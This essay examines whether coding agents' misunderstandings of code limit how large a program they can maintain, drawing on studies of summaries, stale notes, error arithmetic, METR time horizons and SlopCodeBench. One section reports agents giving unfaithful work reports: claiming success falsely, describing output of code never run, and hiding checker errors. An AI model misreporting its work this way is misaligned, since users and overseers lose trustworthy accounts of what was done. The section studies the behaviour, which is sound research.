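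The tasks took place in simulated phone apps, not codebases. In one, a user wanted to reply to a friend with the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs and found that in 29, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Tool output did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted three more.

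Automatically deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. This gain is smaller than one would expect if bad entries alone had caused most of the failures. An agent that misinterprets a request when it writes the summary might also misinterpret it without the summary.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of compaction on an agent's next few actions in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. They stopped agents at 590 points where compaction occurred, then continued from the same state with either the summary or the fuller history. With the summary, the next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be refused. Agents then repeated more of their earlier actions, apparently to recover lost information.

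For coding agents, the main risk may be that a good summary discourages rereading. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *CliffCompaction* that when a summary gets most things right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the files. Their method deletes long tool results without rewriting anything and keeps a short record of each command, so the agent can see that it once opened a file and can open it again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks with this method and 55.5% with summaries when its context was limited to 16,000 tokens. It solved 59.2% with its full history, so deleting old context did no measurable harm as long as the agent could fetch the originals again.

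After code leaves the context window, an agent can still reread the file and get the current, correct text. This matters for the proposed limit on size, because the danger comes from relying on a description of the code instead of rereading it.

### Notes from earlier sessions

Agents keep longer-term notes in memory files, documentation or the project's instruction file. A later session has good reason to trust such a note, since it is meant to save the agent from repeating the work. But the note usually omits its evidence, and the harness may present it as an instruction. If a note about `load_settings` says "callers can safely modify the result", an agent that reads it has less reason to open the function and find the cache.

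Agents don't always correct a note when they see evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated environment whose memory contained two false claims, about which room it was in and what was in a metal pot. The next observation contradicted both. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot through several further updates, although each observation showed that the pot was empty.

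*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives evidence that a false note can make an agent perform worse. After 30 hours in a game world, an agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers copied the agent and erased every mention of this from the copy's memory file, the copy built significantly taller towers. This was only one agent in a game, but the original and the copy differed only in their notes.

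A true statement about code can become false when the code changes. Xu and Wu found that their agents mostly followed outdated instruction files, and they cite two surveys of how common such files are. In 441 company repositories, developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them. In 23.0% of 356 public repositories, a checking tool found instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) points out that this tool checks only names. It can't detect false descriptions of existing code, so the true share of repositories with wrong instruction files could be higher.

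Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents did worse with a stale file than with no file at all. The agents added code to projects whose existing code followed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents. They followed the better practice in every decision when given a correct written standard, in 33% of decisions when given no standard, and in none when given a stale standard that demanded the worse practice.

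Correct notes can give an agent information that the code doesn't contain. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a project had two interchangeable login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. New sessions always chose the unapproved module without a note, but always chose the approved one when they had a note from an earlier session.

But most tasks may not depend on such notes. For *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three real projects, supplying instruction files in different ways. Over 288 runs, the files had no measurable effect on correctness, and Khatri could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. When the agents failed, it was usually because they had designed or connected a feature badly, and rarely because they lacked a fact about the project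 that a file could have supplied. This is evidence that missing or false knowledge of the codebase is not the main cause of failure, at least for tasks of this size.

### False reports of finished work

At the end of a task, an agent reports what it did, and the next session may use that report as a record of the program's state. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with logs of what the agents had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of the reports. They count a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicts it or it goes beyond what the log supports, so some of these claims may happen to be true.

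To see what kinds of claims these were, the researchers examined 339 other claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository. |
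| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output in a way that could hide errors. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without a test that isolated it. |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy when the check had examined the old one. |

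Faulty technical explanations are a larger part of the problem than they appear to be, because many overstated successes also contain a misreading. In one case, the agent was wrong about how its own new code behaved. It reported that a function called `resumeSession` removed certain sessions from a list. The agent had written the filter and the tests passed, but under one condition another function returned early without providing the information the filter needed, so the filter removed nothing. Claims of this type, in which the code failed under a condition that the report covered, made up 20.9% of the 339.

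After noticing a problem, users spent a median of three more messages on it. An unattended agent has no user to object, but its log often contains evidence of the problem. A detector that compared each claim with the log found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct.

Other studies also find that such reports are common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. False reports accounted for 22.58% of these, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Tang and colleagues found that objections became less frequent over time, but that a growing share of them concerned false reports. The paper on overclaiming also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents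 it has started) without verifying them.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine final reports were unsupported by the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the logs. In one unsupported report, GPT-5.6 Sol described the output of its final program, although it had never run that version.

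### Checking documentation before storing it

One response to false notes is to check them before later work relies on them. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents MemDocAgent, which writes documentation for a whole codebase and uses its earlier documents as memory. Systems that document each part separately can contradict themselves. When the researchers had a model compare documents about parts that depended on each other, it found contradictions in an average of 13% of pairs from earlier systems.

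MemDocAgent first finds which parts of the code use which others, so that it can describe `load_settings` before `receipt_header`. It then splits each draft description into separate claims and compares them with stored documents about related parts, using only documents that scored well in their own checks. The agent also grades the draft for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. If the combined score is too low, the agent receives a list of the conflicts and can revise the draft up to twice. If the score is still too low, the system stores the best version anyway, which happened for only 0.08% of components.

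In tests on 20 Python projects, MemDocAgent reduced contradictions by 75.5%. Its truthfulness score, which combines accuracy and relevance, was 0.916 with one underlying model, against 0.835 for the best earlier system. Without the check for conflicts, the score fell to 0.781. Models rewriting a deleted function from its documentation succeeded 46% of the time when the documentation was written with the check, and 28% when it was written without it.

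Documents can agree and still be false, however. Suppose the stored description of `load_settings` contains the false claim about fresh copies, and a draft about `receipt_header` relies on it. The two agree, so the check for conflicts would pass both. The agent could catch the mistake in its own grading, but only if it read the code correctly the second time. The evaluation also used a model to grade truthfulness by reading the code, so it may have missed some errors where that model misread the code the same way the agent did.

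### Naur's argument that documentation is never enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in a 1985 essay, *Programming as Theory Building*, that no documentation can fully convey what a program's builders know. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, Naur used "theory" to mean a practical ability, not a set of statements. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how the program relates to the real-world activities it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new need.

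Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One group built it, and a second group set out to extend it to handle a slightly different language. The second group had the complete code, full documentation and advice from the builders. Even so, it repeatedly proposed additions that would have spoiled the compiler's structure and that ignored facilities it already had. The builders saw the problems at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective.

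Naur thought that better documents could not have solved this. To fit a new requirement into a program, a programmer has to recognise how it resembles something the program already does. Naur held that no set of rules can capture this kind of resemblance, just as none can capture how people recognise a face or a tune. He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that nobody can revive it from the documents alone. An agent that starts every session with only the code and some notes seems to be worse off than the second group, which could at least ask the builders.

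The strongest reply starts from Naur's own definition. If having the theory means being able to explain, justify and modify a program, then an agent that can do these things has the theory, however it got it. The agent can build the theory by reading the code, running experiments and studying past changes, without needing to receive it from a document. It can also rebuild the theory in every session, which would be impractical for a human team. People have also kept many programs working long after the original builders left.

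The experiments described above support part of this reply. A short description of the altered codebases in RepoMirage gave GPT-5 most of what it needed to repair the import chains, and recording one decision ended the mistakes with the login modules. But in both cases the researchers knew which fact the agent would need and wrote it down. Naur's argument concerns requirements that nobody foresaw when writing the notes. It also applies to programs small enough to fit in the context window, because a program's text never contains everything its builders know about it.

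## How errors could add up to a limit on size

An agent can be wrong about many facts without ruining a program. Its errors limit the program's size only if the agent makes them faster than it removes them, and if that gap widens as the program grows. Simple arithmetic shows when that would happen. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

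### When a single mistake ruins the work

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---:|---:|---:|
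| 0.9 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. To do so 99% of the time, it would have to make about 69 times fewer mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula from two assumptions: accuracy stays the same throughout the task, and the model never corrects a mistake. They trace similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time.) But they use the formula to make an optimistic point, that improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the run from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of short questions.

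### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a table that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

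All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just the result of an early mistake carried forward.

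To find the cause, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. The models made more new errors as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

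Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. They did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, apparently because they worked out each turn without looking back at those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals was less successful because the checking used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors.

Reasoning also let models complete longer runs. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could add up more than six numbers in one turn. With reasoning, the longest lists that models could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy were 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

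Adding numbers is very different from programming, and an agent with tools would write a program to do the addition. Sinha and colleagues also read other people's notes on failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks, which cover general research questions, simulated housework and online shopping. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but this is their interpretation of the notes.

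Current coding agents run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning within a conversation is probably weak in them. But while the Qwen3 models could safely ignore their old answers, a coding agent has to build on the files it finds, including any faulty functions and false notes from its earlier work.

### When repairs can't keep up

Mistakes in software can be fixed. `charity_invoice` introduced a fault into the shop program, and a one-line change removes it. Whether the program gets better or worse over time therefore depends on whether repairs outnumber new faults.

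Suppose each change depends on k facts about the rest of the program. Each fact has a probability q of being wrong without anyone catching the error before the change goes in. If every such error causes one fault, a change introduces kq faults on average. Suppose the agent also repairs up to r older faults per change. The number of faults then grows whenever

kq > r

Now let k be 5 plus 1 for every 10,000 lines of code, with q = 0.01 and r = 0.5. At 100,000 lines, a change depends on 15 facts and introduces 0.15 faults, so repairs easily keep up. The limit is 450,000 lines, where a change depends on 50 facts and introduces 0.5 faults, as many as the agent can repair. At a million lines, a change introduces 1.05 faults, and the program gets worse with every change. The next table shows how the limit moves when one assumption changes.

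| Change to the assumptions | Limit in lines |
|---|---:|
| None | 450,000 |
| q falls to 0.005 | 950,000 |
| r rises to 1 | 950,000 |
| k grows by 1 per 20,000 lines | 900,000 |
| k grows by 5 with each tenfold increase in size above 1,000 lines | 1 trillion |
| k stays at 5 at every size | no limit |
| q rises to 0.1 | 0 |

A better language model mainly lowers q, which is the share of facts the agent gets wrong multiplied by the share of those mistakes that go unnoticed. An agent that gets 10% of facts wrong and catches 90% of its mistakes has a q of 0.01. It can halve q by getting only 5% wrong or by catching 95% of its mistakes. Better tests can also raise r, because an agent can repair only the faults it knows about. An agent that often misreads code but tests it well could therefore maintain a larger program than one that reads better but tests less.

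Coupling determines whether there is a limit. If k grows in proportion to the program, improving q and r only raises the limit without removing it, but if k hardly grows, even a fairly careless agent may never reach one. There is little evidence on k. GPT-5 needed to open only one file for more than half of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that many changes depend on few facts even in a large project. But people had organised those projects, and the figure excludes failed repairs.

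Faults would build up gradually after a program crossed the limit. If each change adds 100 lines and the program has no outstanding faults at 450,000 lines, it will have about 50 by the time another thousand changes have brought it to 550,000 lines. An experiment that ended soon after the program crossed the limit could easily miss the limit.

The calculation also leaves out several things that could help or hurt. One is that an agent can find more faults when a program has more of them. If the agent repaired a tenth of all faults with each change, the total at a million lines would settle at about ten. The program would always have some faults, but there would be no size at which it got steadily worse.

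On the other hand, a repair is also a change. If repairs to a million-line program depend on as many facts as other changes do, each one introduces an average of 1.05 faults while removing one. Errors also aren't independent. A note that falsely claims callers can safely modify the result of `load_settings` may cause the same fault in every function written using the note.

### Hiding information to keep changes small

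Programmers were trying to keep k small long before language models existed. Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that dividing a program into modules helps only if one divides it well. His example was a program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text. The conventional design had one module for each stage, such as reading the lines or sorting them. Every stage worked directly on the stored text, so changing the storage format could require changes throughout the program.

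In Parnas's alternative, each module hid a design decision from the others, a principle called information hiding. Only one module depended on how the program stored the lines, and the others called it to get the characters they needed. A programmer could then change the storage by rewriting that module, and a programmer working on the sorting didn't need to know how the lines were stored.

The shop program could hide its settings in the same way. A module could offer a function `tax_rate(country)` that returns a number, and keep the dictionary and the cache private. An agent adding invoices for charities would then have no shared dictionary to alter, so mistakenly believing that each call built a new one would do no harm. Hiding the dictionary this way lowers k. A less drastic option is to have `load_settings` return the dictionary in Python's read-only wrapper, `MappingProxyType`. The line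 `settings["tax"] = 0` would then raise an error immediately, which lowers q by exposing the mistake.

Information hiding rarely works perfectly. `tax_rate` may be slow, fail for an unknown country or return an outdated rate after someone edits the file, and callers may need to know about any of these. An unexpected requirement can also affect several modules at once. If the shop had to charge different taxes on different products, `tax_rate(country)` would no longer be enough, and every function that called it might have to change. An agent can also weaken the design by accessing a module's internal data directly. Researchers can measure whether agents do this as they extend a program.

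### People maintain programs nobody fully understands

A large operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody knows all of them. Its developers misunderstand parts of it, yet people rely on it every day. If imperfect understanding were enough to limit the size of programs, human teams would have reached that limit long ago.

This objection refutes the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which any steady rate of wrong explanations eventually makes a program unmanageable. The same calculation applies to people. Teams lower k by dividing the program into modules, lower q by reviewing each other's changes, and raise r by collecting reports from users. These measures aren't always enough, since some old programs become so hard to change that their owners replace them.

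But the success of human teams doesn't prove that agents can do the same. In a team, someone has often worked on a module for years and can warn colleagues about an assumption that appears nowhere in the code. An agent usually starts with only the files and some notes, which Naur considered inadequate. An agent that builds a program from scratch must also decide how to divide it into modules, while human maintainers usually inherit that structure.

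Agents have advantages too. To check whether anything alters the shared settings, an agent could read all ninety files that call `load_settings` in minutes, while a programmer would probably look at only a few. Several agents could also each take charge of one module, as people do. So the comparison shows that programs far beyond anyone's full understanding are possible, but it doesn't show which of them an agent can maintain.

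### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, which seems to directly test whether errors add up. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human working time at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

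In March 2025 the longest such horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If q halved at the same pace, it would halve four times in a little over 14 months, raising the illustrative limit from 450,000 lines to almost 8 million. Nobody has shown that q falls as fast as horizons grow, but a limit observed in one year's agents may not hold for the next year's.

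The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% when the human completion times were treated differently. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into roughly 12 or 62.

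The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate success at other lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. With a 50% horizon T, the chance of completing a task of length t is

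2^(−t/T)

For T = 27 hours, an agent completes an 8-hour task about 81% of the time. It completes a task twice as long as the horizon 25% of the time, because the task lasts two half-lives. Ord explains this the same way as the calculation with n steps does, in that a longer task contains more subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct prediction for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but notes that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

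In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since accepted another analyst's finding that a curve with a falling hazard fits the agents better. The new formula raises t/T to a power κ, with κ around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both formulas to a horizon of 27 hours.

| Task length in human time | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, κ = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
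| 1 hour | 97% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 108 hours | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard would count against the idea that agents become more prone to failure the longer they work on a task. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve across different tasks can't show what happens within one. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half 100 hours. The combined success rate is 72% at 10 hours and 41% at 40 hours, whereas a constant hazard that gave 72% at 10 hours would give only 26% at 40. The hazard seems to fall only because most of the longer tasks that succeed are the easier ones, with the 100-hour half-life.

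Zhao uses the agreement between repeated attempts at the same task to separate differences between tasks from what happens within them. In a finding Zhao cites, an agent either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. After separating the two, Zhao finds no model whose hazard clearly falls. The hazard seems to rise for five leading models in METR's first data release, but in the second release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also requires assumptions that the data can't verify, and the apparent rise could mean only that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an agent.

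*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the measure. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks that took them 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

If agents built on their own errors, we would expect the hazard to rise, but these data don't establish that it does. The agreement between attempts suggests another cause of failure. If random slips caused most failures, an agent would often fail a task once and pass it the next time. Failing the same task every time suggests that the task contains something the agent can't do, however few steps it takes.

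### Why working time is not program size

A programmer may spend three days tracking down a fault and then change one line, or write thousands of lines of routine code in the same time. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can build and maintain any program a person could write in 27 hours, or that it fails on larger programs.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what could make a large program difficult. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes them as self-contained and mostly "low-context", meaning they don't require prior knowledge of a codebase. k is therefore small for these tasks. An agent could do well on 27-hour tasks of this kind and still fail at a one-hour change that depends on fifty facts from across a large program.

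Work inside companies may be harder for other reasons too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which can include vague requests and unclear goals as well as large codebases.

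A time horizon also depends only on whether the agent passes each task, not on the state of the code it leaves. `charity_invoice` passed its own test, so a benchmark with only that test would count it as a success. The fault would affect only later work on the program, which METR's tasks don't include.

Finally, a large project consists of many smaller tasks. Suppose building a program takes a hundred tasks of eight hours each, and an agent has an 81% chance of completing each one. If it never notices a failure, the chance that all hundred are right is about one in 1.4 billion. If it notices every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, it needs about 123 attempts on average. An agent with the same horizon could therefore be almost certain to fail or could finish with about a quarter more work, depending on how well it checks. To find out where real agents fall between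 these extremes, researchers have to let them extend the same code many times or build whole programs.

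## What happens to code that an agent keeps extending

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents extend their own code repeatedly, over 36 problems with 196 stages in total. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality code or text that AI produces in large amounts.)

At the first stage of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later stage it receives a new specification and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it did before. The specification describes only how the program must behave from the outside, and the agent decides how to divide it into functions and files. The agent never sees the tests. Each stage has three scores, each stricter than the one before:

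- The core score counts a stage if the program passes the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows.
- The isolated score also requires it to pass the stage's other new tests, which cover error handling and less obvious cases.
- The strict score also requires it to pass every test from earlier stages.

### A search program in five stages

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code.

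1. The tool searches Python files for an exact text or a regular expression, which is a formula for a set of texts, such as "any four digits". It prints the position of every match.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule can apply to only some of the languages.
3. It accepts patterns with placeholders that match the structure of the code. The pattern `$X == $X` finds any comparison of something with itself, so it matches `price == price` but not `price == tax`.
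4. It can select pieces of code by their type and automatically rewrite what it finds.
5. It also supports Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the program at stage 1 will have to rework much of it at stages 2 and 5. If it keeps everything about a language in one module, as Parnas recommended, it only has to extend that module.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, describes how three older models handled stage 3. GPT-5.2-Codex ended up with a function of more than 140 lines that contained four copies of the code for building a search result. Anyone who later changes the result format has to find and change all four. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the existing search function skip the new patterns and handled them in a separate loop, again with copied code. Claude Opus 4.5 did better by adding one branch to the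 existing function and putting the new logic in its own class, although the program then reprocessed every pattern for every file.

### Two measures of decay

Orlanski and colleagues call the first measure structural erosion. It shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. The function `ship`, with one loop and one condition, has a complexity of 3. Each function then gets a mass:

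mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten small functions of 16 lines each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, so the ten together also have a mass of 160. Erosion is 160/320 = 0.50.

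Now the agent adds a feature by inserting five more conditions into the large function, which grows to 144 lines. The function's mass rises to 21 × 12 = 252, and erosion rises to 252/412 = 0.61. If the agent had written the feature as three more small functions, erosion would have fallen to 160/368 = 0.43.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Neither measure depends on whether the program works.

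### More complexity at each stage

The researchers tested 15 models. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 between the first and last stages. The cost of a stage grew by a factor of 2.2.

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources. Over eight stages, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard Python module, but the last used a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

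For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, taking up to 30 versions of each from its history.

| Measure | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

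The difference in averages is large, and it hardly depends on how popular the human projects were. The growth rates are harder to compare because a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements in a young program, while a step for a GitHub project is the gap between two randomly chosen versions, often of a mature program. The verbosity measure may also be biased against agents, because the researchers based its patterns partly on wasteful code that agents had written.

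High verbosity isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each type of model and repeats code across those files.

### Cleaner code did not pass more tests

Orlanski and colleagues also gave three models a prompt that told them to avoid large functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. The table compares this prompt with the standard one, which asked only for a program that met the specification.

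| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, quality | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, quality | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, quality | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The quality prompt made the code much cleaner from the start, but the code then generally got worse at about the same rate as without the prompt. Only GPT-5.4's code ended up cleaner than it began. No model's strict score improved, and GPT-5.5's fell by more than five points. A prompt that told models to plan first also made the code cleaner but lowered all three models' strict scores.

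Erosion at one stage hardly predicted failures at the next, as it should have if complicated code made later changes fail. Its correlation with the next stage's pass rate was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The researchers tried nine versions of the measure, and the strongest correlation was −0.136. The program's length was a better but still weak predictor, at −0.212. Length was more strongly correlated with the cost of the next stage (0.502).

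*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested more directly whether removing complexity improves an agent's work. A tool flagged the functions that were too complex as agents worked on SlopCodeBench. The agents then edited 87% to 94% of those functions, and erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage. But they passed no more tests than agents given only a general reminder. The difference ranged from zero for a GLM model to 5.8 points lower for Claude Haiku.

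*Metrics-in-the-Loop* suggests that these programs may be too small for bad structure to matter yet, which is plausible. One of the larger examples in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* is a circuit simulator of 5,204 lines, built by Opus 4.5. At ten tokens a line, that is about 52,000 tokens, and an agent can read all of it before making a change. An agent couldn't do that with a program a hundred times larger, and might depend much more on good structure. But the evidence so far that erosion causes failures is weak.

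### Decay or missed details

No model in the paper solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8%. Since then, models have improved greatly on many other programming tests, but Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard showed a best strict score of only 16.3% in November 2026. The table shows some of the leaderboard's results. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons.

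| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
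| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for the GitHub projects, so agents don't inevitably write bloated code. Erosion hasn't improved consistently, and GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.79. With more reasoning, Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code but got a slightly lower strict score.

An agent can fail a stage in several ways, and only some of them involve damage to old code. The low strict scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that agents can't keep a growing program working. Converting the percentages into numbers of stages separates the different kinds of failure.

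| Result at the stage | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5, medium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed a core test or produced no program | 65 | 60 | 51 |
| Passed the core tests but failed another new test | 76 | 74 | 87 |
| Passed all new tests but failed an older one | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Passed every test | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Total | 196 | 196 | 196 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three stages, which could easily be chance. In the largest group of stages for all three models, the main feature worked but the program failed a less obvious new test. Such a failure may be unrelated to decay. At stage 3 of the search problem, for instance, an example in the specification shows how to order several matches, but Orlanski and colleagues note that no rule states it. An agent that understands the existing code can still fail by missing this requirement.

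A mistake like this also lowers later strict scores. If the program never orders the matches correctly, the same test fails again at stages 4 and 5, even if the agent does everything else right. So some stages in the third row may contain no regression, only an old mistake that the agent never fixed. Stages in the first two rows may also contain features that the agent broke. The scores can't show how often that happened.

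In 18 of the 36 problems, GPT-5.5 had no strict success at any stage, so it had already failed a test at the first stage, before there was any old code to misunderstand or damage. The paper also gives no scores for human programmers on the same tests, so it is unclear how many of the less obvious requirements a careful person would have caught.

Some evidence suggests that extending the code gets harder. On average, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. But later stages may simply require harder features. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same task to agents starting from agent-written code and agents starting from good human-written code.

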